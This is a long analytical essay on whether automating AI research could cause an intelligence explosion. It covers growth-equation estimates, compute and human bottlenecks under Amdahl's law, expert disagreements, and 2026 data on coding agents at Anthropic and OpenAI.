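Small differences in λ can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes three months and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.6 − 0.5), or about 1.072, so the next doubling takes 1/1.072, or 0.933, times as long. The first three doublings take 3 months, 2.8 months and 2.6 months, and the first ten take 3 × (1 − 0.933^10) / (1 − 0.933), or about 22 months, in total. If λ is 0.5, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes three months. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes 1.072 times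 as long as the last.

| λ | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 months | about 22 months | twice the starting pace |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months | the starting pace |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 months | about 42 months | half the starting pace |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So even the slowest row of the table fits more than seven years of such progress into three and a half. But this is due more to the assumption that the first doubling takes three months than to the loop. Most of the estimates of current algorithmic progress that the group collected range from threefold to tenfold a year, or a doubling about every four to eight months. If the first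 doubling took seven and a half months, the top row's total would rise from 22 months to 56.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, r would again be 1.2, but ten doublings would take about 17 months instead of 22.

### How researchers have estimated the returns

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency in a field by the growth rate of research effort in that field. If efficiency doubles every two years and research effort doubles every two and a half years, and both have been growing steadily, r is 1.25.

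That is about the value that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI found for software in 2024, according to *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could affect the economy. The fields they studied included computer vision and computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their study as the most detailed on the returns to software research, and treats it as suggestive but not conclusive. Chess programs are very different from frontier language models, and *GATE* allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β, which is enough to put r well above or well below 1.

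Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and judged that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies for the finding that algorithmic progress would not accelerate by itself with a fixed staff and no AI labour feeding back into the work. The estimates therefore favour acceleration only if the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency.

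*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives more recent estimates. As Chan and colleagues report them, the central values for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval is entirely above 1.

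Chan and colleagues use the averages from that work, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to estimate how quickly a recursion might accelerate. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the current pace by one estimate. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

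A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and each became more productive when others joined. Whitfill and Wu, like most people who use the equation, cap λ at 1. Doing so here while keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion still holds, but the odd value suggests that the data may be measuring something else.

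Growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates. They come from years in which companies were buying far more chips as well as hiring more researchers, and some algorithms work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer trains with a great deal of computing power and relatively small gains otherwise. An estimate that credits all of these gains to researchers will be too high for AI research that speeds itself up on a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field, which misses anyone whose work in a neighbouring field helped. Chan and colleagues think this omission could push the estimate in either direction.

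Other omissions suggest r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may be impossible to replace with any number of mediocre ones.

Another problem is that the data show how much the computing needed to *train* a model of a given ability has fallen, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends on the computing needed to *run* one. Chan and colleagues assume that training gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, and they admit that this assumption is questionable. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this type of model describes an explosion of labour and largely leaves out intelligence. He thinks it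 may therefore be a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more effective than making them cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: more research from each chip, and fewer tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters only while people still do part of the work.

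The uncertainty about whether r is just above or just below 1 may matter less to a rival state than to economists. The equation describes how the pace of progress changes after automation, but not how far it jumps at the start, when a huge AI workforce replaces a small human one. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They note that the answer depends on how automation is defined, since a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones.

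Suppose the jump is eightfold and r is only 0.8, as in the bottom row of the table. The pace then falls by about 7% with each doubling of efficiency, so progress takes 30 doublings, a billionfold improvement, to slow to the speed it had under human researchers. With the same λ and a β of 1, it slows to that speed after five doublings. A loop with diminishing returns can therefore produce either an enormous advance or a brief spurt. The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues leaves out any jump, because it starts from today's pace.

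Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the loop as it runs now, with people still in it. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of better models on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on the models. If the product is above 1, the loop can accelerate without more staff or chips. By their rough calculation, this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been around 9% per point. It appears to be rising, but the estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, which people do not always judge well.

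### Whether chips for experiments would run short

AI researchers share chips, and they can learn much of what they want to know only by training a model and seeing how it performs. If chips for experiments become scarce, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them, and adding more researchers would help little.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing, perhaps by choosing experiments carefully, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips raises research effort only towards a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible,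 because human researchers alone could then cause explosive growth.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, computing and labor are good substitutes. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggested that the two are good substitutes.

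In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. These models grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers would not help without extra experiments.

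So the same 27 observations support both a recursion that chips barely constrain and one that barely starts. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The data for the first version are better, but if that version were right, accounting for the size of the newest models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate greatly.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing that companies use for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem, especially for the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing for research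 and development and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about how companies divide their computing, which matters a great deal here.

Davidson had already addressed the general objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay for Forethought. Part of the reply is that a bottleneck can prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense and still allow a very large speed-up. Assuming a σ of about 0.83, which makes labour and computing complements, Davidson calculates that software progress would become about 30 times faster if a company today had an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers but no new chips.

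If labour and computing start with equal weight in the usual formula, the largest possible speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). A σ of 0.83 gives roughly 30, a σ of 0.77 gives about 10, and a σ of 0.5 gives only 2. The tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore compatible with a real shortage of chips, but only if σ is about 0.77 or higher. It would be impossible if the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu were anywhere near correct.

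Better algorithms may also ease the shortage. If a discovery halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters much whether one can replace the other. The discovery does not help, however, if every experiment has to keep up with the newest and largest models, because developers will also use it to make those models more powerful.

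Much of the dispute is about whether small experiments can predict results in large models. Researchers can already make some of these predictions. If they could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand with the computing power that one full-size experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that this would not change their conditions for an explosion if the thousandfold saving stayed constant. The saving would have to grow, which could happen if automated researchers were better than people at learning from small experiments and kept improving. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed and say that only more data will settle the question, but AI companies own most of the relevant data.

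### How long each turn takes

In the top row of the example, with r at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 45 months. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach one, but in the standard equation a singularity appears whenever r is above 1, however slightly. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, so the values are not comparable with those above, although the threshold is again 1.)

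Ord traces this to a simplification in the equation, which treats improvement as continuous, as though each discovery took effect immediately. A real loop moves in steps, because the AI researchers have to design, train and deploy a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions.

A singularity, in the sense of unlimited improvement by a finite date, requires the time per generation to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year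 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the improvement at each step.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI system might take only seconds to redesign the software through which it uses its tools, but it would soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improved. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The most important delay at present is probably the training run, which can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers might shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability sooner. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

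If a training run takes three months, the benefits arrive all at once when it ends, and researchers spend part of the time working with a model they already know how to improve. Progress could still be faster than one doubling every three months, since a single generation could be several times better than the last.

Ord uses these considerations to sketch how a recursion might unfold. At first, AI improves exponentially at a rate limited by the speed of human researchers. As automation spreads, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so for a while growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by the speed of machines. Finally, growth levels off as the systems approach some limit. The standard equation might describe the second phase well but be misleading if applied to the third.

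### Ceilings

Efficiency cannot rise forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the level at which AI first automates research completely. The low end would allow about 20 doublings, twice as many as in the example, and the high end more than 50. But these are guesses about algorithms no one has invented, and Ord lists several reasons progress might stop sooner. Neural networks may have limits that a different approach would not, and the available training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills.

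Some parts of the process also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses half of what the chip can do, it can improve only twofold. When AI researchers help with one part of the work and not another, the neglected part comes to account for most of the computing used. Suppose a task has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts the first stage's use a thousandfold. The total falls from 100 units to just over 50, and further work on the first stage saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect short growth spurts of this kind, which an observer could easily mistake for the start of sustained growth.

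Data could also become a limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers increasingly respond by letting models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This suits AI research because an AI system can change a piece of code and quickly measure whether it runs faster, whereas an answer in biology may depend on a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Recursive improvement could therefore produce systems that are superb at improving algorithms long before they are equally good at other things. This possibility is more reassuring to a rival state than any of the ceilings on efficiency, because the state mostly fears what AI could do in those other areas.

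### A faster curve of the ordinary shape

Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion, though one remained a credible possibility. The paper on dynamics ends with a warning that automation could greatly speed up progress even without a singularity. If A(t) is the path AI would have followed with human researchers, automation might change it to A(10t), the same curve run ten times as fast. The world would then get a decade of progress every year.

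Hendrycks and colleagues assume the same tenfold speed-up, and they also say that a recursion could outpace rivals without being explosive. Their case for deterrence therefore doesn't require r to be above 1, only that automated research be several times faster than human research for long enough to matter. The greatest threat to this weaker claim is a shortage of chips for experiments, which could limit the speed-up from the start.

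An explosion would also be hard to recognize as it begins. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the process behaves over its whole course. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a singularity, but if the rate kept rising by the same amount each month, growth would never reach one. Near the threshold, tiny differences in the returns lead to completely different futures, and existing measures of AI ability are too rough to detect those differences. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which can at least be measured in calendar time.

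## Why full automation is treated as different in kind from partial speed-ups

The growth equation links the number of researchers directly to the quality of the software, which makes sense only if AI systems do all the research. While people still do some of it, better software speeds up only part of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja trace the danger to "machine-speed AI research", and research cannot run at machine speed if it has to keep waiting for people. This is the best argument for putting the trigger at full automation instead of at, say, 90%. The argument works well if the human share of the work stays fixed, but less well if that share keeps shrinking.

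### The slowest step

Computer engineers call the underlying rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project would take human researchers 100 days. If AI systems do 90% of the work at 100 times human speed, their part takes 0.9 days and the human part still takes ten, so the project is finished in 10.9 days, about 9.2 times as fast. If AI systems do 99% of the work, the project is finished in just under two days, about 50 times as fast. If they do all of it, the project is finished in one day, 100 times as fast.

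| Share of work automated | Speed-up with AI at 100 times human pace | Speed-up with AI at 1,000 times human pace | Ceiling with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | none |

In the 90% row, making the AI systems ten times faster cuts their part from 0.9 days to 0.09, but people still need ten days for theirs, so the overall speed-up rises only from 9.2 to 9.9. When people have nothing left to do, the same improvement makes the whole project ten times faster. Faster AI therefore speeds up research by the same factor only when no human step remains.

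The dilution is large enough to stop the loop from accelerating. In the 90% case, the AI systems' part takes only a twelfth of the project's time, so making them 1% faster speeds up the project by less than 0.1%. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a fully automated loop accelerates. At the same values, if a faster project is treated as having proportionally more researchers, progress accelerates only while the AI systems' part takes more than five sixths of the time. If people always kept 1% of the work, the loop would speed up until the AI systems were about 20 times as fast as people, and would slow down after that.

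By then, though, the project would be running at about 17 times its original pace. The table also shows no jump in speed at 100% automation. With AI at 100 times human pace, automating the last thousandth of the work raises the speed-up only from 91 to 100, so someone measuring the pace of research on the day the last person left would notice very little. Full automation matters later, as the AI systems improve further.

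Amdahl's law is mostly useful as a warning against judging a whole process by its fastest part. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of an engineer's time and an AI tool does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.2 times faster. The figures are illustrative, and the paper cautions that real workflows are not serial. For example, an engineer can test one design while the tool writes the next.

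### Working around people

Letting people and AI systems work at the same time saves time, but it can at most halve the total. In the 99% case, the people need one day and the AI systems need slightly less, so working side by side takes one day instead of almost two, which is as fast as full automation.

A team can gain much more by doing less of the human part and more of the rest. Suppose people choose which experiments to run, and AI systems run them. If experiments become easy enough to run, the team can try fifty mediocre ideas instead of spending a week working out which one is best, so plentiful AI labour replaces some of the human judgement. Economists use σ, the elasticity of substitution, to measure how well it does so, as they also do for labour and chips.

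Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI works out what this means for the ceiling in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share p of the tasks and the supply of AI labour is unlimited, the most research a project can do, compared with what its people could do alone, is

(1 / (1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is zero, AI work cannot replace human work at all, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 10 times when AI does 90% of the tasks. At the same 90%, the limit is about 370 times if σ is 0.61 and more than 700,000 times if σ is 0.83. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit, and it hardly matters whether people still have a task to do.

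The middle value also changes how much a project gains from better AI before it nears the ceiling. With 90% of tasks automated and AI labour worth 100 times the human workforce, Tadepalli's model gives about 68 times as much research as people alone would do. Multiplying the AI labour by ten raises that to about 207 times, a threefold gain. The same increase would give a gain of 8% under Amdahl's law and a tenfold gain under full automation. With moderate substitution, the difference between partial and full automation is therefore still large, but it is a difference of degree.

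Nobody knows which value of σ is right for AI research. The figure of 0.61 comes from *GATE*, and models of this kind rely heavily on estimates of how well capital replaces labour across the economy. Research could be quite different. Running more experiments can make up for a poor choice among known ideas, but may not help a team that is asking the wrong question.

### A human share that keeps shrinking

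Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed split between work that can be sped up and work that cannot, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out for computer hardware. In AI research the split moves, because a new model usually works faster than the last one and also takes over tasks that the last one could not do. If AI works at 100 times human pace, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% makes research more than five times faster, while keeping the share at 90% and making the AI ten times faster adds only 8%. Chan and colleagues think this may be what sets AI apart from earlier technologies that helped to improve themselves. Better chips have long run better chip-design tools, but each advance in AI software can speed up a larger share of the work than the one before.

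In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate without limit. This requires AI both to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the human tasks limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to do more kinds of work without supplying any more labour.

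To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, and infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After excluding the part of the trend that came from bigger computers, Tadepalli estimates this side of the loop at 3.45, where anything above 1 is fast enough, with a wide 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

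The estimate stays above 1 even in the case that Amdahl's law describes, where AI work can't replace human work at all. Setting σ to zero in Tadepalli's formula, with the other central figures unchanged, lowers the estimate from 3.45 to about 1.35. On these numbers, the human share still shrinks fast enough for progress to accelerate. The argument that full automation is different in kind therefore depends much more on whether the human share stops shrinking than on how easily AI work can replace human work.

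In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of draws. The tasks left to people are the only obstacle in 7%, and AI's running costs falling too slowly is the only obstacle in 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are weak and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. The most doubtful assumption about the human bottleneck is that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. A person may need only an hour to decide to abandon a line of research, but if AI stays bad at such decisions, the human share could stop shrinking even as the time horizon keeps growing.

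Economists are divided on whether this will happen. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that AI could in principle produce a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar conclusion in 2026, and Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". But in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues treat that result as indirect evidence, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

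### What divided the experts

The disagreement had already come up at a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025. For a day and a half, researchers from the leading AI companies met people from government, universities and civil society to discuss how far the automation of AI research could go. According to CSET's January 2026 report on the workshop, participants often misunderstood each other because they pictured the process differently.

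In the scenario the report calls "explosion", AI does more and more of the work, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. Tasks that are hard to automate slow progress for a while, but eventually they are automated too. In "fizzle", automation spreads in the same way, but each round of progress contributes too little to sustain the next. In "Amdahl's law", AI never learns to do certain jobs, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres, so people keep doing them and progress stays manageable. In "expanding pie", people keep finding that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

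Of these, the expanding pie poses the biggest problem for a trigger at full automation. CSET notes that research might advance very rapidly in that case even though people remain central to it. A country could then build up a long lead without ever starting a recursion. If the fizzle picture is right, the trigger could instead lead a rival to attack a fully automated project whose progress was about to stall.

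The participants agreed that companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and most expected them to do so more. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they disagreed about how likely it was. One group expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in at least some important areas.

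Much of this disagreement was about whether the tasks AI had already taken over were representative of the rest. People who expected fast progress took the rising share of automated tasks as a sign that the remaining ones would follow. Sceptics thought AI had started with tasks that were unusually easy to describe and check, so fast progress on those would only bring it to the next obstacle sooner.

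The two sides also read the same failures differently. Models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. One side took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other, and CSET concluded that new data might not settle the question in advance.

Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, which was not true a year earlier. This favours the first group only to a degree, because coding is the bottom rung of CSET's ladder of research tasks. The higher rungs are running experiments, proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to do all of them. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and it warned that there might be little data about them until shortly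 before full automation.

The forecasters cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were cautious too. They gave only an 18% chance that, if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, progress would be fast enough to fit six years of advances into two. The report mentions some obstacles that benchmarks miss, such as managing ambiguous goals and the long time it can take to learn whether a new algorithm has helped.

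### When people stop being the bottleneck

Taking people out of research does not bring p to 100% if something else also can't be sped up. Suppose that, in the 100-day project, people's work takes ten days, training runs that nobody can shorten take another ten, and AI systems do the remaining 80 days' worth at 100 times human pace. The project then takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. If the AI systems take over the people's work as well, it takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Removing the last people nearly doubles the pace. But although the project is now fully autonomous, making the AI ten times faster would add only another 8%, the same gain as in a project where people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest.

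Computing could therefore become the new bottleneck just as people stop being one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a future, in which AI systems design their own successors and the pace depends entirely on how much computing they have and how quickly they learn to use it more efficiently. The dispute about chips for experiments therefore affects this argument too. If experiments limit progress severely, the last step to full automation is just one more improvement. The two bottlenecks still differ, because AI researchers can find ways to reduce the computing that experiments need but can do much less to make people think faster.

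Anthropic thinks a different future is more likely in the near term, one in which AI does most of the development work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, because human reviewers could not keep up once Claude was writing much more code. Claude now checks proposed changes too, which takes some of the load off the reviewers but by no means all of it. In Anthropic's own retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

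Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. It says that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so each person can steer much more research than before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws a similar distinction between routine work and new problems. It cites Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's, which suggests using extra capacity to take on more problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. It predicts that this will help with routine work but not with new problems, where people have to think things through one step at a time.

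Taken strictly, Amdahl's law doesn't support Anthropic's claim that the gains would compound. If people always keep between 1% and 9% of the work, research can become at most 11 to 100 times faster, and beyond that limit better AI doesn't speed it up. The gains would keep compounding only if the human share kept falling or AI helped people choose directions faster.

But a one-off gain of that size could be enough to alarm a rival. If people do 9% of the work and AI does the rest at 100 times human pace, research runs ten times as fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes the same speed-up for a full recursion, so the danger it describes could arise while people still do some of the research. On this evidence, full automation does differ from a partial speed-up, because people can no longer slow the loop down, but a rival could be in serious danger well before then.

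### Approaching the line gradually

Not all researchers who study the loop treat full automation as the dividing line. Two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a research note for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to fully autonomous growth. They avoid it as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Ord keeps the term but applies it to the whole range, including cases where people still do almost all the work. The strength of the feedback is probably closer to what a rival should fear than the absence of people. Feedback strength would make a poor trigger, though, because even economists can estimate it only roughly from what the companies publish.

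Like Delaney, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state could approach full automation in small steps. The speed-up that AI gives researchers will grow smoothly, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and a rival that waits for full automation has almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguous lines can still deter. They argue that the law restrains people even though it uses deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", while tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is particularly fragile. They add that rivals can clear up some of the uncertainty by talking, and if that fails, an early and limited act of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far. This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is vague, but a weaker one to the complaint about small steps. Uncertainty may make the advancing state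 cautious at first, but each unanswered step suggests that the next one is safe too. The later steps also matter more, because each further percentage point of automation adds more speed than the one before.

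## How much AI research was automated by late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and beat skilled people on some well-specified experiments. People still chose the problems and decided which results to believe, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have started recursive self-improvement. Most of the evidence about how close they were to it comes from the two companies. This evidence is unusually detailed but covers only what they chose to measure and publish.

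### Code and output

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic's method of tracing authorship misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. But coding ranks lowest on CSET's ladder of research tasks, and a company could have AI write all of its code while people made every decision about what the code was for.

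Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and ignores quality. The timing of the increase is more informative than its size. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code in addition to suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 when Claude began to work alone for longer.

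In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

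Even if the staff were right, AI progress at Anthropic would not have been four times as fast. If people's work takes up half of a project's time and training runs take up the other half, making the people four times as productive makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long.

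OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured its researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A second instalment in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the figure reached $23,000 a day for some researchers.

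These figures measure how much work researchers are handing to agents but very little about the value of the results, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI also found that each of its active experimenters was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company also had far more computing power by then, so we can't tell from its data whether the agents or the extra chips caused the increase. Estimates of returns to research have the same problem.

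### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's November figures come closer to measuring research itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

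Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. That weakness matters for the feedback loop because better code would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

The method has some weaknesses. In its September analysis, OpenAI had an AI classifier read researchers' sessions and judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The time a person would have needed is also an estimate. The analysis counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

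These figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers presumably kept much of the work they expected an agent to get wrong, so a 46% success rate does not mean that agents could do 46% of the research. However, researchers delegated longer and more ambitious work as the year went on. If the tasks within each time band became harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

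An unsupervised project would need much higher success rates. Suppose it consists of ten tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and nobody notices when one fails. The chance that all ten succeed is less than one in 2,000. If each task has a 79% chance of success, the chance is still only about 9%. An agent that could tell when it had failed and try again would do far better, so the ability to recognise failures may matter as much as the success rate on each task.

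Anthropic reports a higher success rate, 76% in May 2026, on the most open-ended problems that its staff gave to Claude Code, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. The 76% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the companies sorted their tasks differently and Anthropic had another copy of Claude judge whether each session had gone well.

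OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. Whether meeting that goal would produce a recursion depends on whether the supervisors would still shape the research or only check that it was safe.

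### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI systems have done best on tasks where success is already defined. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

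Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and should not be read as a gain in real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on the training of actual language models is a better guide to real gains. The speed-up is more useful for comparing models, since they all started from the same code, and that comparison shows a very large improvement within a year.

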